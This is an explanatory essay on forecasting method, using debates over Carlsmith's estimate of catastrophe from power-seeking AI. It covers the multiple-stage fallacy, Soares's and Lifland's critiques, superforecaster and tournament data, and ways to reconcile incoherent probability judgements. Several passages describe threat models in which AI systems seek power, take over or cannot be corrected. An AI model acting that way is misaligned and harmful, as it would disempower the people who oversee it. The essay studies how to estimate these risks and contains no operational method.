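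He allowed an exception for claims that need many unlikely things to be true. If an urn holds equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, nobody should expect to draw a magenta one. The chance of drawing another colour is 94%, exactly the confidence he was objecting to. His objection therefore depends on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that needs many unlikely things to be true.

Carlsmith answered that he was open to 5% being too low, though it sometimes seemed too high to him. He would raise his estimate if his particular reasons for hope failed, or if people with a record of predicting such events decades ahead gave higher numbers. He was less persuaded that a good method should rate a true claim as likely. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his 100 predictions, people should doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right.

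Another commenter argued that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" aren't symmetrical when X is specific, because most things as specific as people building an AI that outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers them don't happen. The commenter added that a single cause might explain several of the steps, in which case discussing that cause would be more productive.

Bensinger is right that forecasts of 5% and 95% express equal confidence, but this is no reason to start at 50%. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are only one way to divide up the future, and people's estimates change with how the possibilities are divided, as the doctors' diagnoses showed.

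### What reversing the premises can catch

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares objects to the positive versions in Carlsmith's appendix. The original argument makes catastrophe *conjunctive*, meaning that several things must all happen, so reversing its premises makes survival *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several things is enough. Hedging each of six premises towards 50% would pull the chance of disaster towards 1 in 64 in the original version, and the chance of survival towards 63 in 64 in the reversed one. Soares is therefore not reassured when a conjunctive 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a disjunctive 95% chance of survival.

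Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive wording to counteract a different bias, some people's tendency to give low probabilities to any claim because they think scepticism is a virtue.

Reversing the premises can reveal that habit. Suppose Carlsmith's numbers are correct, but a forecaster takes a fifth off every probability she writes down. She gives the six steps to disaster 52%, 64%, 32% and so on, which multiply to a 1.3% risk. She gives the six ways of escaping disaster 28%, 16%, 48% and so on, which leave a risk of 11.3%. If she estimates each list without referring to the other, the gap between the two results shows that her probabilities are skewed.

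But a forecaster who moves every answer a fifth of the way towards 50% gets 4.3% from both lists, because raising an unlikely premise's probability lowers its opposite's by the same amount. Soares worries about this habit, so his objection is correct on this point.

### What survival would need

Soares's alternative is to write the argument for survival as a list of requirements too. His example says that for humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs:

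1. at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
2. the technical problem of alignment to be pretty easy (75%)
3. a research culture that pays competent attention to alignment (60%)

These three probabilities multiply to a 22.5% chance that humanity survives and a 77.5% chance that it doesn't, though none of them looks alarming by itself. Soares says the numbers aren't his own and only show what someone trying to look suitably uncertain might write. He thinks the hard part is reconciling a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival, and he fears that Carlsmith's result depends mostly on which outcome was framed as a conjunction.

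The following year, Soares published a much longer list under his forum username, So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He names about sixteen requirements for avoiding catastrophe, concerning the state of the world, the technical work and the organisations that build AGI. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody can leak the technology. The scenarios are disjunctive because failing to meet any one requirement could cause catastrophe.

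He doesn't assign probabilities to the items. If each had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of all sixteen coming true would be 2.8%. At 95% each, it would be 44%. A list this long is at least as exposed to the multiple-stage fallacy as Carlsmith's six premises.

Soares anticipates this criticism and agrees that the items are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competently humanity handles AGI. He also says that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

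Carlsmith's advice to turn shared causes into premises works well here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent and meets each requirement with 95% probability. Otherwise, it meets each with 70% probability. The average chance of meeting each requirement is 72.5%, and multiplying sixteen of those gives 0.6%. Treating the two cases separately gives 4.7%, eight times as much, almost all of it from the competent case.

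The example also shows a gap in Soares's defence. With 32 requirements instead of 16, the estimate falls to 1.9%, well below the 10% chance of competence. His floor holds only if a competent humanity would be nearly certain to meet every requirement, however many he lists.

### Arguments that have both shapes

Carlsmith doesn't accept that every argument should be put in conjunctive form for both outcomes, because he thinks some outcomes require more things to happen than others. Soares replies that in this case survival requires more. He also thinks listing ways to survive will push Carlsmith's estimate of survival far too high, unless Carlsmith is better than he seems at giving extreme conditional probabilities.

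An argument can also change shape partway through. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts with two steps that any AI catastrophe needs in its model: transformative AI arrives (p₁), and AI takes over (p₂). After that there are two ways for things to go wrong. The AI in charge may be badly aligned (p₃), or it may be well aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people can't correct it (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

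p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 18.75%, including 6.25 points from the second route. Up to the takeover, disaster requires everything on the list, so a single failure is enough for safety. After the takeover, safety requires both alignment and corrigibility, so disaster follows if either fails. The question of whether catastrophe is "really" conjunctive therefore has no good answer for this model, because catastrophe is conjunctive only up to the takeover.

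### Surviving without all three conditions

Carlsmith found Soares's three-part example helpful, but he said the result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions. Humanity surely has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve a fairly easy version of the problem.

If survival is certain when all three conditions hold, and has probability *r* when at least one fails, then

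P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775*r*

With *r* at zero, this is Soares's 22.5%. With *r* at 50%, it is 61%, so the risk falls from 77.5% to 39% even though the three premise probabilities haven't changed. To get the risk down to Carlsmith's 5.1%, *r* would have to be 93%. Anyone who accepts both the 5.1% and these three probabilities must think that humanity would usually be fine even if something on the list went wrong.

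Carlsmith had trouble saying what the "probability that you need all three" would mean, since it seems to be a probability about his own probabilities. It is easier to ask how likely survival is after each kind of failure. The survival chances in this table are invented:

| What happens | Share of futures | Chance of survival | Futures that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 22.5% | 100% | 22.5% |
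| There are fewer than 20 years to prepare | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| There is time, but alignment is hard | 12.5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| There is time and alignment is easy, but the research culture is poor | 15% | 80% | 12% |

The total is 67%. A critic can now say which number is wrong. Soares, for instance, might think 60% is far too high for the second row, while Carlsmith might think 20% is too low for the third.

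Read literally, the list also conflicts with Carlsmith's 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. His six-premise catastrophe can't happen in those futures, however poor the research culture is. He therefore can't agree that survival requires all three conditions, since that would cap the probability of survival at 22.5%. Soares could fix this by applying the list only to the other 65% of futures. If the three probabilities stayed the same and survival in those futures required all three conditions, the risk would be about 50%.

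Carlsmith also suggested an argument that doesn't count steps on either side. Its two premises are that AGI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how dangerous it would be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2070. She thinks there is a 20% chance that MIRI is right and the risk from AGI is 90%, and otherwise she puts that risk at 5%. Her overall estimate is then 14%. This formulation makes the shared cause explicit, but it replaces a judgement about AI with a judgement about a group of people, and she still needs a way to estimate the 5%.

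### When 5% and 77.5% conflict

Even without these changes, 5% and 77.5% don't contradict each other, because both are lower bounds on the probability of catastrophe. If Soares's three conditions are all necessary, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%, so the total risk is at least 77.5%. A risk of 80% would be consistent with both figures.

The conflict depends on the further claim that the six premises leave out very little. Carlsmith accepts this claim, since he would raise his estimate by only a percentage point or two to cover other routes to disaster. For his 5.1% and Soares's illustrative 77.5% both to be right, the omitted routes would have to add at least 72 percentage points, fourteen times as much as the route Carlsmith describes.

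*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes it harder to overlook these omissions by giving them a term of their own. If C is the catastrophe that the argument describes and E is a permanent existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term includes, for example, a gradual loss of human power without any catastrophe of the specified kind. Someone who writes down only the first term may later quote it as the whole risk. If both terms were written down, Carlsmith and Soares could each estimate the second and see whether they disagree about the six premises or about the risk covered by the second term.

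They would also have to settle on one outcome. Soares's example concerns whether humanity is still alive in 2070. Carlsmith would count it as a catastrophe if people were alive but permanently disempowered, but not if they had died in a pandemic unrelated to AI.

### How would the danger end?

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related criticism. He thinks readers give lower estimates when asked how to avoid catastrophe than when asked how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares reaching such a state to board games, where players often aim for a position where they are confident of winning, even though the game isn't over.

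His final goal is a world with well-aligned AI systems and practically no chance that anyone will create dangerous ones. An intermediate goal might be that the main developers agree to slow down, and use safer kinds of AI to police the rest and to do alignment research.

The main reason for this change of question is that many people could cause the catastrophe. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises prompt readers to imagine one AI system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a point where no one deploys such a system. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64%, but a reader who pictured a single typical developer would answer 5%. Real developers' risks aren't independent, since they copy each other's methods and face the same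 regulators, so the true figure would be lower than 64%.

Carlsmith thought this widened the question too far. To estimate the chance of a nearly ideal outcome, he would have to consider people misusing well-aligned AI, mediocre futures without obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said his report could have emphasised this more.

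Lifland accepted that dangers unrelated to AI were out of scope, but he still wanted to know which states, ideal or not, would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. He thought the usual question should at least be paired with this one.

That narrower version avoids most of Carlsmith's objection, but a lasting safe state isn't necessary for avoiding catastrophe by a particular date. Humanity could avoid catastrophe until 2070 without having solved the problem, because nobody has built APS systems or because it has been lucky. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the world reaches lasting safety before 2070 without a catastrophe first, the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is at most 60%. The 60% also includes futures in which the danger continues but no catastrophe has happened by then.

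Fewer of those futures stay unresolved when the date is later. At a steady risk of 2% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 45% over 30 years and 87% over a century. Lifland's question is therefore more informative about the long run than about the next few years.

### Too many ways to go wrong

Listing more routes to an outcome can inflate its probability, just as listing more requirements can shrink it. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum calls this a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance, the total risk is 9.6%. A forecaster who is unwilling to go below 5% for any route would give each one 5% and get a total of 40%.

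People rarely do this calculation. They more often call the case for something disjunctive and leave the listener to conclude that it must be likely. For example, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It says this claim has "a disjunctive character" because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

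The number of advantages matters less if the same obstacle could make all of them insufficient. Suppose there are five advantages, each with a 50% chance of being enough. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is enough is 97%. But perhaps the main doubt about each is that scientific progress depends on slow physical experiments, which would hold back both a fast AI and a mathematically brilliant one. In the extreme case, either all five are enough or none is, and the probability is still 50%.

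As with any list of routes, the remedy is to judge each one assuming the earlier ones have failed. If speed turned out not to be enough, for example, a forecaster should also become more doubtful that mathematical ability would be enough.

Carlsmith's reversed premises are ways of escaping disaster, so overestimating the probability of each would inflate his estimate of safety. This would mean underestimating the risk of disaster, which is the error Soares suspects him of.

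Some experience from forecasting supports listing the steps to an event. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft wrote that geopolitical forecasters tend to overestimate the chance that something happens. Their estimates usually fall when they ask what else must happen before an armed clash becomes a war. Those forecasters can detect this bias because many of their questions have been resolved. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the same downward correction may not apply.

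### Testing each step

Before multiplying probabilities, a forecaster can ask of each step whether the outcome could happen without it and whether it would guarantee the outcome by itself. The table applies both questions to steps from this dispute.

| Step | Outcome | Possible without it? | Guaranteed by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seeking power permanently disempower humanity | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | Hardly | Nearly: Carlsmith says 95% |
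| There are strong incentives to build APS systems | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | Yes, if researchers build them out of curiosity | No |
| APS systems aren't feasible by 2070 | Avoiding the six-premise scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare | Survival to 2070 | Yes | No |

Steps that are necessary for the outcome belong in a product of probabilities. Carlsmith says that almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes disempowerment, so disempowerment counts as a necessary step. The infeasibility of APS systems would be enough on its own to prevent the catastrophe, and sufficient steps like this belong in a list of alternative routes. If no step is sufficient alone, the forecaster should ask whether the steps are sufficient together.

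Strong incentives and 20 years of preparation make the outcome more likely, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Each therefore needs two conditional probabilities, one for when the step is true and one for when it is false. Suppose she gives survival an 80% chance with at least 20 years to prepare and 45% with less. If both cases are equally likely, survival has a 62.5% chance. If she had treated the 20 years as necessary, she would have counted only the first case and answered 40%.

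She can then judge how far a step is from being necessary. Carlsmith would add little probability for catastrophes without strong incentives, so he loses little accuracy by treating that premise as necessary. But the 45% chance of survival without 20 years is too large to ignore. If the two conditional probabilities for a step are almost the same, she can remove it from the list, because knowing whether it is true would hardly change her forecast.

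## What forecasters answered when they judged one risk by several routes

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected probabilities for the six premises in Carlsmith's report from 21 superforecasters it had asked to review the report. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. Open Philanthropy lists a $231,000 contract for this work and for forecasts of when AGI will arrive and whether it will cause a catastrophe.

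Ten of the 21 counted as AI experts. All 21 worked alone at first. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters joined in there. A final round of updates followed in May 2023.

The survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy: did the product of a forecaster's six probabilities differ significantly from the probability they would have given the same scenario directly, and in which direction? The public table of forecasts has no column for the answers, but it lists an overall probability for nearly every forecaster next to the six premises, so readers can do the multiplication themselves.

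### Individual answers

For 13 of the 21 forecasters, the overall probability is the product of their six premise probabilities, allowing for rounding. One gave premise probabilities that multiply to 0.0000018% and an overall probability of 0.000002%. Nobody has an intuition that precise, so these forecasters probably calculated the overall figure by multiplying. Their answers are coherent, but they don't show whether a direct estimate would have agreed.

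Four forecasters gave an overall probability that clearly doesn't match:

| Forecaster | Product of the six premises | Overall probability given | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 6.6 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 3.8 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.3 |

The multiple-stage fallacy would make the product too low, and the product is the lower number in three of the four rows. But the two largest gaps probably have a more ordinary explanation. In both cases, the expert gave an overall probability identical to their answer for the fifth premise, that AI's power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity. They may have copied that number, or read one of the two questions differently than Carlsmith intended. Expert 4 gave the first four premises a combined probability of 2.4%, so no answers to the last two could have brought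 the product up to 5%.

That leaves two modest mismatches in opposite directions, which is too little to show a general tendency.

The other four entries are also largely inconclusive. One forecaster wrote "less than 1%", which is consistent with a product of 0.01%. Another gave two sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. The table shows the averages of these answers, and the average premise probabilities needn't multiply to the average overall probability. A third left a premise blank. The fourth gave the overall risk as "20% or around 0%".

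Carlsmith has also published reviews by twelve other people, including philosophers and AI safety researchers. Nine of them gave a number for every premise, and for eight of them the overall probability is again close to the product of those numbers. The exception, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

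Kokotajlo's objections to the report included the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have trusted his direct estimate more than the product. He also argued for giving some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself. To get 65% from the premises while keeping 77% for the first, he would have needed to average about 97% on the other five instead of 89%. Few people could say with confidence which average is right, but the choice changes the result by 21 percentage points. Part of the gap might also come from scenarios outside the six premises, which reviewers' overall figures sometimes included.

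Eli Lifland estimated the two events separately. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that AI brings about. These numbers are compatible, since the second event includes the first. They imply that other scenarios add between a sixth and a third to the six-premise risk. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two is a similar fraction of his 5.1%, so the two men disagree much more about the size of the risk than about what share of it the premises cover.

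### A shared premise can hide a mismatch

Nate Soares is the only reviewer with published numbers for two formulations. He reached 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The gap looks small partly because both formulations start with the same 85% probability that people can build dangerous AI systems by 2070. If they can, the risk is 90% with three premises and 81% with six, which leaves a 10% or 19% chance of avoiding disaster. In log odds, these two risks differ by 0.76, about twice the gap between the totals.

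The difference affects one of his conclusions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares says that most of humanity's chance of survival comes from having more time than he expects. That is true of his three-premise version, where late arrival accounts for 15 of the 23 percentage points of survival. In his six-premise version, it accounts for 15 of 31, slightly less than half. It therefore helps to compare the parts where two formulations differ as well as their totals.

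### Why medians don't multiply

Good Judgment's headline figures are the superforecasters' medians from the May 2023 round, which were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40% for the six premises. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Their medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall probability was 1%, five times as high.

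It is tempting to read this as the multiple-stage fallacy at work in a group of excellent forecasters. But medians can disagree in this way even if every member of the group is coherent. Suppose three people give two premises these probabilities:

- Ann: 90% and 20%, which multiply to 18%
- Ben: 20% and 90%, which multiply to 18%
- Cat: 20% and 20%, which multiply to 4%

The median for each premise is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the three products is 18%. If Cat had given 90% and 90% instead, the medians would multiply to 81%, and the median product would still be 18%. So the product of the medians can be too low or too high. The two medians may come from different people, so their product may not match anyone's view.

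The same thing could have produced the May figures. Imagine three superforecasters who all accept the group's medians for the first three premises and differ on the rest:

| | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Product of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 25% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Second | 60% | 5% | 85% | 1.1% |
| Third | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Median | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1.0% |

Each of them multiplied correctly, and together they reproduce all six of Good Judgment's premise medians and the 1%. The real group may or may not have looked like this. The gap between 0.2% and 1% could arise whether many forecasters gave incoherent answers or none did.

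Other groups show how unreliable the comparison is. The second row of this table is the May round, and the other two use the individual forecasts that Carlsmith published:

| Group | Product of the median premises | Median overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 21 superforecasters working alone, 2022 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Nine reviewers who gave all six premises | 9.6% | 3.5% |

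In the first and third rows the product is the higher number, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy would make it the lower one. The nine reviewers are the clearest case. Eight of them were coherent to within rounding, and replacing Kokotajlo's 65% with his 44% leaves the median at 3.5%, so the entire gap in their case comes from taking medians before multiplying.

The answers from the superforecasters working alone also show why the product of the medians came out too high. Twenty of them gave a number for every premise, and eleven of the twenty gave at least one premise a probability of 5% or less. But they doubted different premises. At most eight went that low on any one premise, so every median stayed well above 5%. Multiplying the medians for these twenty people gives 1.0%, while multiplying each person's own numbers first and then taking the median gives 0.14%.

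Between the two rounds, the product of the median premise probabilities fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. Discussion would therefore seem to have reassured the group by the first measure and alarmed it by the second. New members had joined, existing members had changed their minds, and some of them may have stopped multiplying their premise probabilities to get an overall figure. The published individual forecasts come from the solitary round, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

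### AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2200

The superforecasters also judged the risk without using Carlsmith's premises. In May 2023 their median probability that AGI will exist by 2070 was 40%. Assuming that it does, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI will drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%.

The 2.4% is consistent with the 1% for the six premises, because the later deadline allows another 130 years for a catastrophe. But it is an incomplete estimate for 2200, because the group gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and the 2.4% leaves out every future in which it arrives after 2070.

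The two routes constrain each other a little. If the systems that disempower humanity in Carlsmith's scenario would count as AGI, then the catastrophe he describes can only happen in the 40% of futures that have AGI by 2070. An overall risk of 1% then means a risk of at least 2.5% within those futures. The group's answer of 6% is above that minimum, so the answers pass this check, though combining medians calls for caution.

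The 80% chance that people can build APS systems by 2070 is also twice the chance of AGI. Carlsmith notes that the two are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. Anyone who accepts both numbers, and thinks that AGI would also meet the APS definition, must believe that half the futures with feasible APS systems have no AGI.

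### Totals and causes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For risks other than AI, the best data comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They estimated the probability of global catastrophes from particular causes, and separately the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these superforecaster medians for 2100:

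| Cause | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, judged separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The sums are new calculations. Hadshar's table also has a line for biological risk as a whole, but the institute got it by adding the two pathogen rows, so it isn't a separate judgement, and including it would count those rows twice. The pathogen figures come from a later survey of most of the participants, because the tournament's funders worried about spreading hazardous information. The sums therefore combine answers from two occasions.

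The total is about one percentage point above the sum for catastrophes and more than double the sum for extinction. The mismatch is larger still in the extinction forecasts for 2050, where AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic causes add up to 0.04%, against a total of 0.3%. There are no pathogen figures for 2050, but the superforecasters put extinction from pathogens at only about 0.01% by 2100, so including pathogens would still leave the sum well below the total.

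A total above the sum of the listed risks can be coherent if the list of causes is incomplete. But the unlisted causes would then account for 0.53 percentage points of the 1% risk of extinction by 2100, so a superforecaster who holds both views thinks humanity is more likely to die out from something not on the list than from AI, the largest risk on it. Some may believe this, and it would be worth asking them which causes they have in mind.

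Support theory would predict the reverse, with the separate causes adding up to more than the total. But the tournament doesn't refute the theory, because adding medians can also mislead. If three people each give a different one of three dangers 5% and the other two 0.1%, the median for every danger is 0.1% and the medians add up to 0.3%, although each person's total is 5.2%. A group of specialists with different worries could easily produce this pattern. To find out whether individual superforecasters were incoherent, someone would have to compare the sum of each person's answers with the total that person gave.

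*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 3% chance. These published medians don't help here because the AI experts were only some of the experts, so subtracting one number from the other would compare different groups of people.

Forecasters may also have put little care into the very small numbers. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that they had almost nothing to gain from refining an answer such as 0.4%, though it doesn't accept that weak incentives explain away the results. Still, a total of exactly 1% could be a round number that means "very unlikely", and if so, it would be wrong to read much into its being twice the sum. For the dates after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, which gave them no particular reason to make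 their own answers add up.

Events will not settle the matter either. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a forecaster who gave AI extinction a 0.4% chance over one who gave it 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

### One conditional question with two readings

After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a follow-up question about the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Their median answer was 1%. The same people had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI.

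Hadshar treats the 1% as a forecast of extinction from AI. On that reading, the two answers limit what these superforecasters can believe about AGI. Extinction from AI is at least as probable as AGI by 2070 followed by extinction from AI, so

0.225% ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × 1%

and the probability of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%. The Good Judgment group's 40% would break that limit, although its members were working with a different definition of AGI. The tournament's experts gave 2% without the assumption and 6% with it, which limits them to about 33%.

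But the follow-up question didn't specify extinction caused by AI, so someone who took it literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. The superforecasters' median answer was 1%, the same as their median for extinction from any cause without assuming AGI. On the literal reading, then, AGI wouldn't change the risk of extinction. That is hard to reconcile with their ranking AI as the most likely cause, so most of them probably did answer about AI. If some didn't, the 1% is a median of answers to two different questions, and the 22.5% limit doesn't hold.

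## Turning several answers into one estimate

When a forecaster's two formulations give different probabilities, she should ask herself how she read each one before averaging them, because her answers may concern different events. This is easier for her than for the tournament's organisers, who would have to go back to 78 people to learn how each of them read the question about extinction given AGI. If her answers concern the same event, she can treat them as imperfect measurements of one opinion and combine them.

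### Finding the premise that changed

Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe an official at a government agency setting rules for storing nuclear waste. He had to compare the severity of different radiation injuries. He rated one death as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and one child born with impairments as bad as two deaths. Together, these ratings imply that one child born with impairments is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when he compared the two directly, he put the number at 1.1.

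The official had been thinking about sterility in two ways. When he compared it with death, he thought of its effect on population growth, which didn't seem too serious. When he compared it with an impaired child, he thought of the anguish of a person who can't have children. Once he saw this, he considered both aspects in every comparison and resolved the conflict without much trouble. Averaging 40 and 1.1 would have combined his answers to two different questions.

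A premise can change its meaning in the same way. To find which one did, the forecaster calculates what probability each premise would need for the two totals to agree, keeping the others fixed. In Carlsmith's shorter version, for example, the 20% would have to be 22.6%. She then asks whether she pictured the same event and assumed the same earlier premises in both versions. Perhaps "disempowerment" made her think of a sudden coup in one and a gradual loss of influence in the other. She chooses one meaning and estimates the premise's probability again. If she only substitutes the value that makes the totals agree, she may hide the error without correcting it.

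Sometimes neither number needs to change. Daniel Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while his six premises imply 44%. If the 65% included scenarios outside those premises, the two numbers may not conflict, and averaging them to about 55% would give an estimate of neither the six-premise scenario nor the wider risk.

A forecaster should also check the arithmetic and the units. Brown and Lindley give two example estimates of the demand for electric lighting. One doubles a 1968 figure to allow for growth, which gives 2 billion kilowatt-hours. The other multiplies a million users by two bulbs each, a thousand hours per bulb and an average of fifty kilowatts, which they put at about 4 billion. The product is actually 100 billion, or 0.1 billion if "kilowatts" is a slip for watts. Either result is so far from 2 billion that the forecaster should recheck the inputs before deciding how to weight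 the two methods.

The example simplifies a real problem. An official at the US Federal Energy Administration had to give Congress estimates of energy demand, and he had up to a dozen ways of making each one. The results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. In such cases officials had often presented the estimate they thought best and suppressed the others.

Brown and Lindley also criticise decision analysts who keep the answer from the more complex model and drop the direct estimate. A person may be better at judging an outcome that resembles cases she has seen than at judging an unfamiliar conditional probability, so the complex model's answer shouldn't automatically replace her direct estimate. Someone who writes only one formulation doesn't face this choice because she never discovers the conflict.

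### Stated probabilities as measurements

If the forecaster finds no change of meaning, she has to decide how far to move each number, which the rules of probability don't determine. The statistician Leonard Savage complained about this gap in 1954. He remarked that people give up the opinions they feel unsure of and keep the ones they feel sure of, but that no theory made "sure" and "unsure" precise. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, try to turn his remark into a calculation.

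They compare the forecaster to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't fit on one map. The surveyor assumes that the real positions obey the rules of geometry and that his measurements contain errors. He then looks for the positions that fit the measurements best. Lindley and colleagues likewise assume that the forecaster has a coherent opinion, which she reports imperfectly:

stated probability = coherent probability + error

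For instance, a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, an 80% chance of rain the day after if it rains tomorrow, and a 20% chance of rain on both days. The first two imply 32% for both days, not 20%. How much to adjust each of the three numbers depends on how large its error is likely to be.

Lindley and colleagues describe two ways to reconcile the stated numbers. The *internal approach* is to estimate the coherent opinion behind them. In the *external approach*, an investigator treats the numbers as evidence about the world and uses them to update his own probability.

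The two approaches can give quite different answers. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, separately, a 30% chance of not happening. The 60% is 0.41 in log odds. The 30% implies a 70% chance that the event happens, which is 0.85. If both answers are equally reliable, the internal approach averages the log odds to get 0.63, or 65%.

The external approach requires information about the forecaster. Suppose the investigator starts at 50% and expects the forecaster's log odds to centre on +1 for events that will happen and −1 for events that won't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Her answers look much more like those she usually gives for events that happen than for events that don't, so he ends up at 77%. In an extreme case, a meteorologist always gives rain a 60% chance before wet days and a 40% chance before dry ones. Anyone who knows this can be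 sure of rain on hearing 60%, even though the meteorologist isn't.

A weather service has the records for this calculation, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. To update on Carlsmith's 5% this way, a reader would have to guess what he would have written both if a catastrophe were coming and if one weren't.

The internal approach needs less information, but it estimates only what the forecaster would believe if her opinions were consistent. It doesn't test whether those opinions are right.

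It is also doubtful that everyone has one coherent opinion to measure. Brown and Lindley ask whether there is a single best way to reconcile everything a person thinks, but they don't settle the question. Carlsmith's estimate varied so much with his mood that his opinion may be closer to a range than a number.

Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that to correct a forecaster's errors, someone has to judge how large they are, and those judgements may themselves conflict. Correcting them would take a further set of judgements, and so on without end. They stop the regress by assuming that the judgements at one level are coherent. They think this is reasonable because a fallible person can often detect and repair her own inconsistencies in a more reflective mood, with a pencil and paper.

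### The nearest coherent set

In practice, the internal approach usually means finding the coherent set of probabilities that is closest to the stated ones. The method is *weighted least squares*. Among all the coherent sets, the forecaster chooses the one that minimises

the sum of *w* × (stated value − adjusted value)²

where *w* is a weight for each number, equal to one divided by the variance of its error. Firm judgements get large weights and move little. Someone may give 50% both to heads on a coin toss and to Cambridge winning the Boat Race, but further thought could change only the Boat Race figure. To measure firmness, Lindley and colleagues asked a person to give a range around each probability. They took the width of the range as a guide to the standard deviation, so a judgement with a range twice as wide gets a quarter of the weight.

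They apply the method to a man who puts his chance of dying from cancer at 35%. He also thinks he has a 40% chance of getting cancer and, if he gets it, a 70% chance of dying from it, which multiply to 28%. Assume that his errors in all three numbers are independent and have the same variance. An error of one point in the 40% changes the product by 0.7 points, and an error of one point in the 70% changes it by 0.4. The variance of the product is therefore 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 times that of the direct estimate. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives

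(35% + 28%/0.65) / (1 + 1/0.65) = 31%

The product gets more weight because multiplying by numbers below one shrinks the errors. This effect becomes extreme when the probabilities are small. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's six premise probabilities, which multiply to 5.1%, but gives the same scenario 12% when she judges it directly. The table shows how least squares combines her two estimates under two assumptions about her errors.

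| Assumption about the seven stated probabilities | Weight of product relative to direct estimate | Reconciled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of equal size in percentage points | 19 | 5.5% |
| Errors of equal size in log odds | 0.9 | About 8% |

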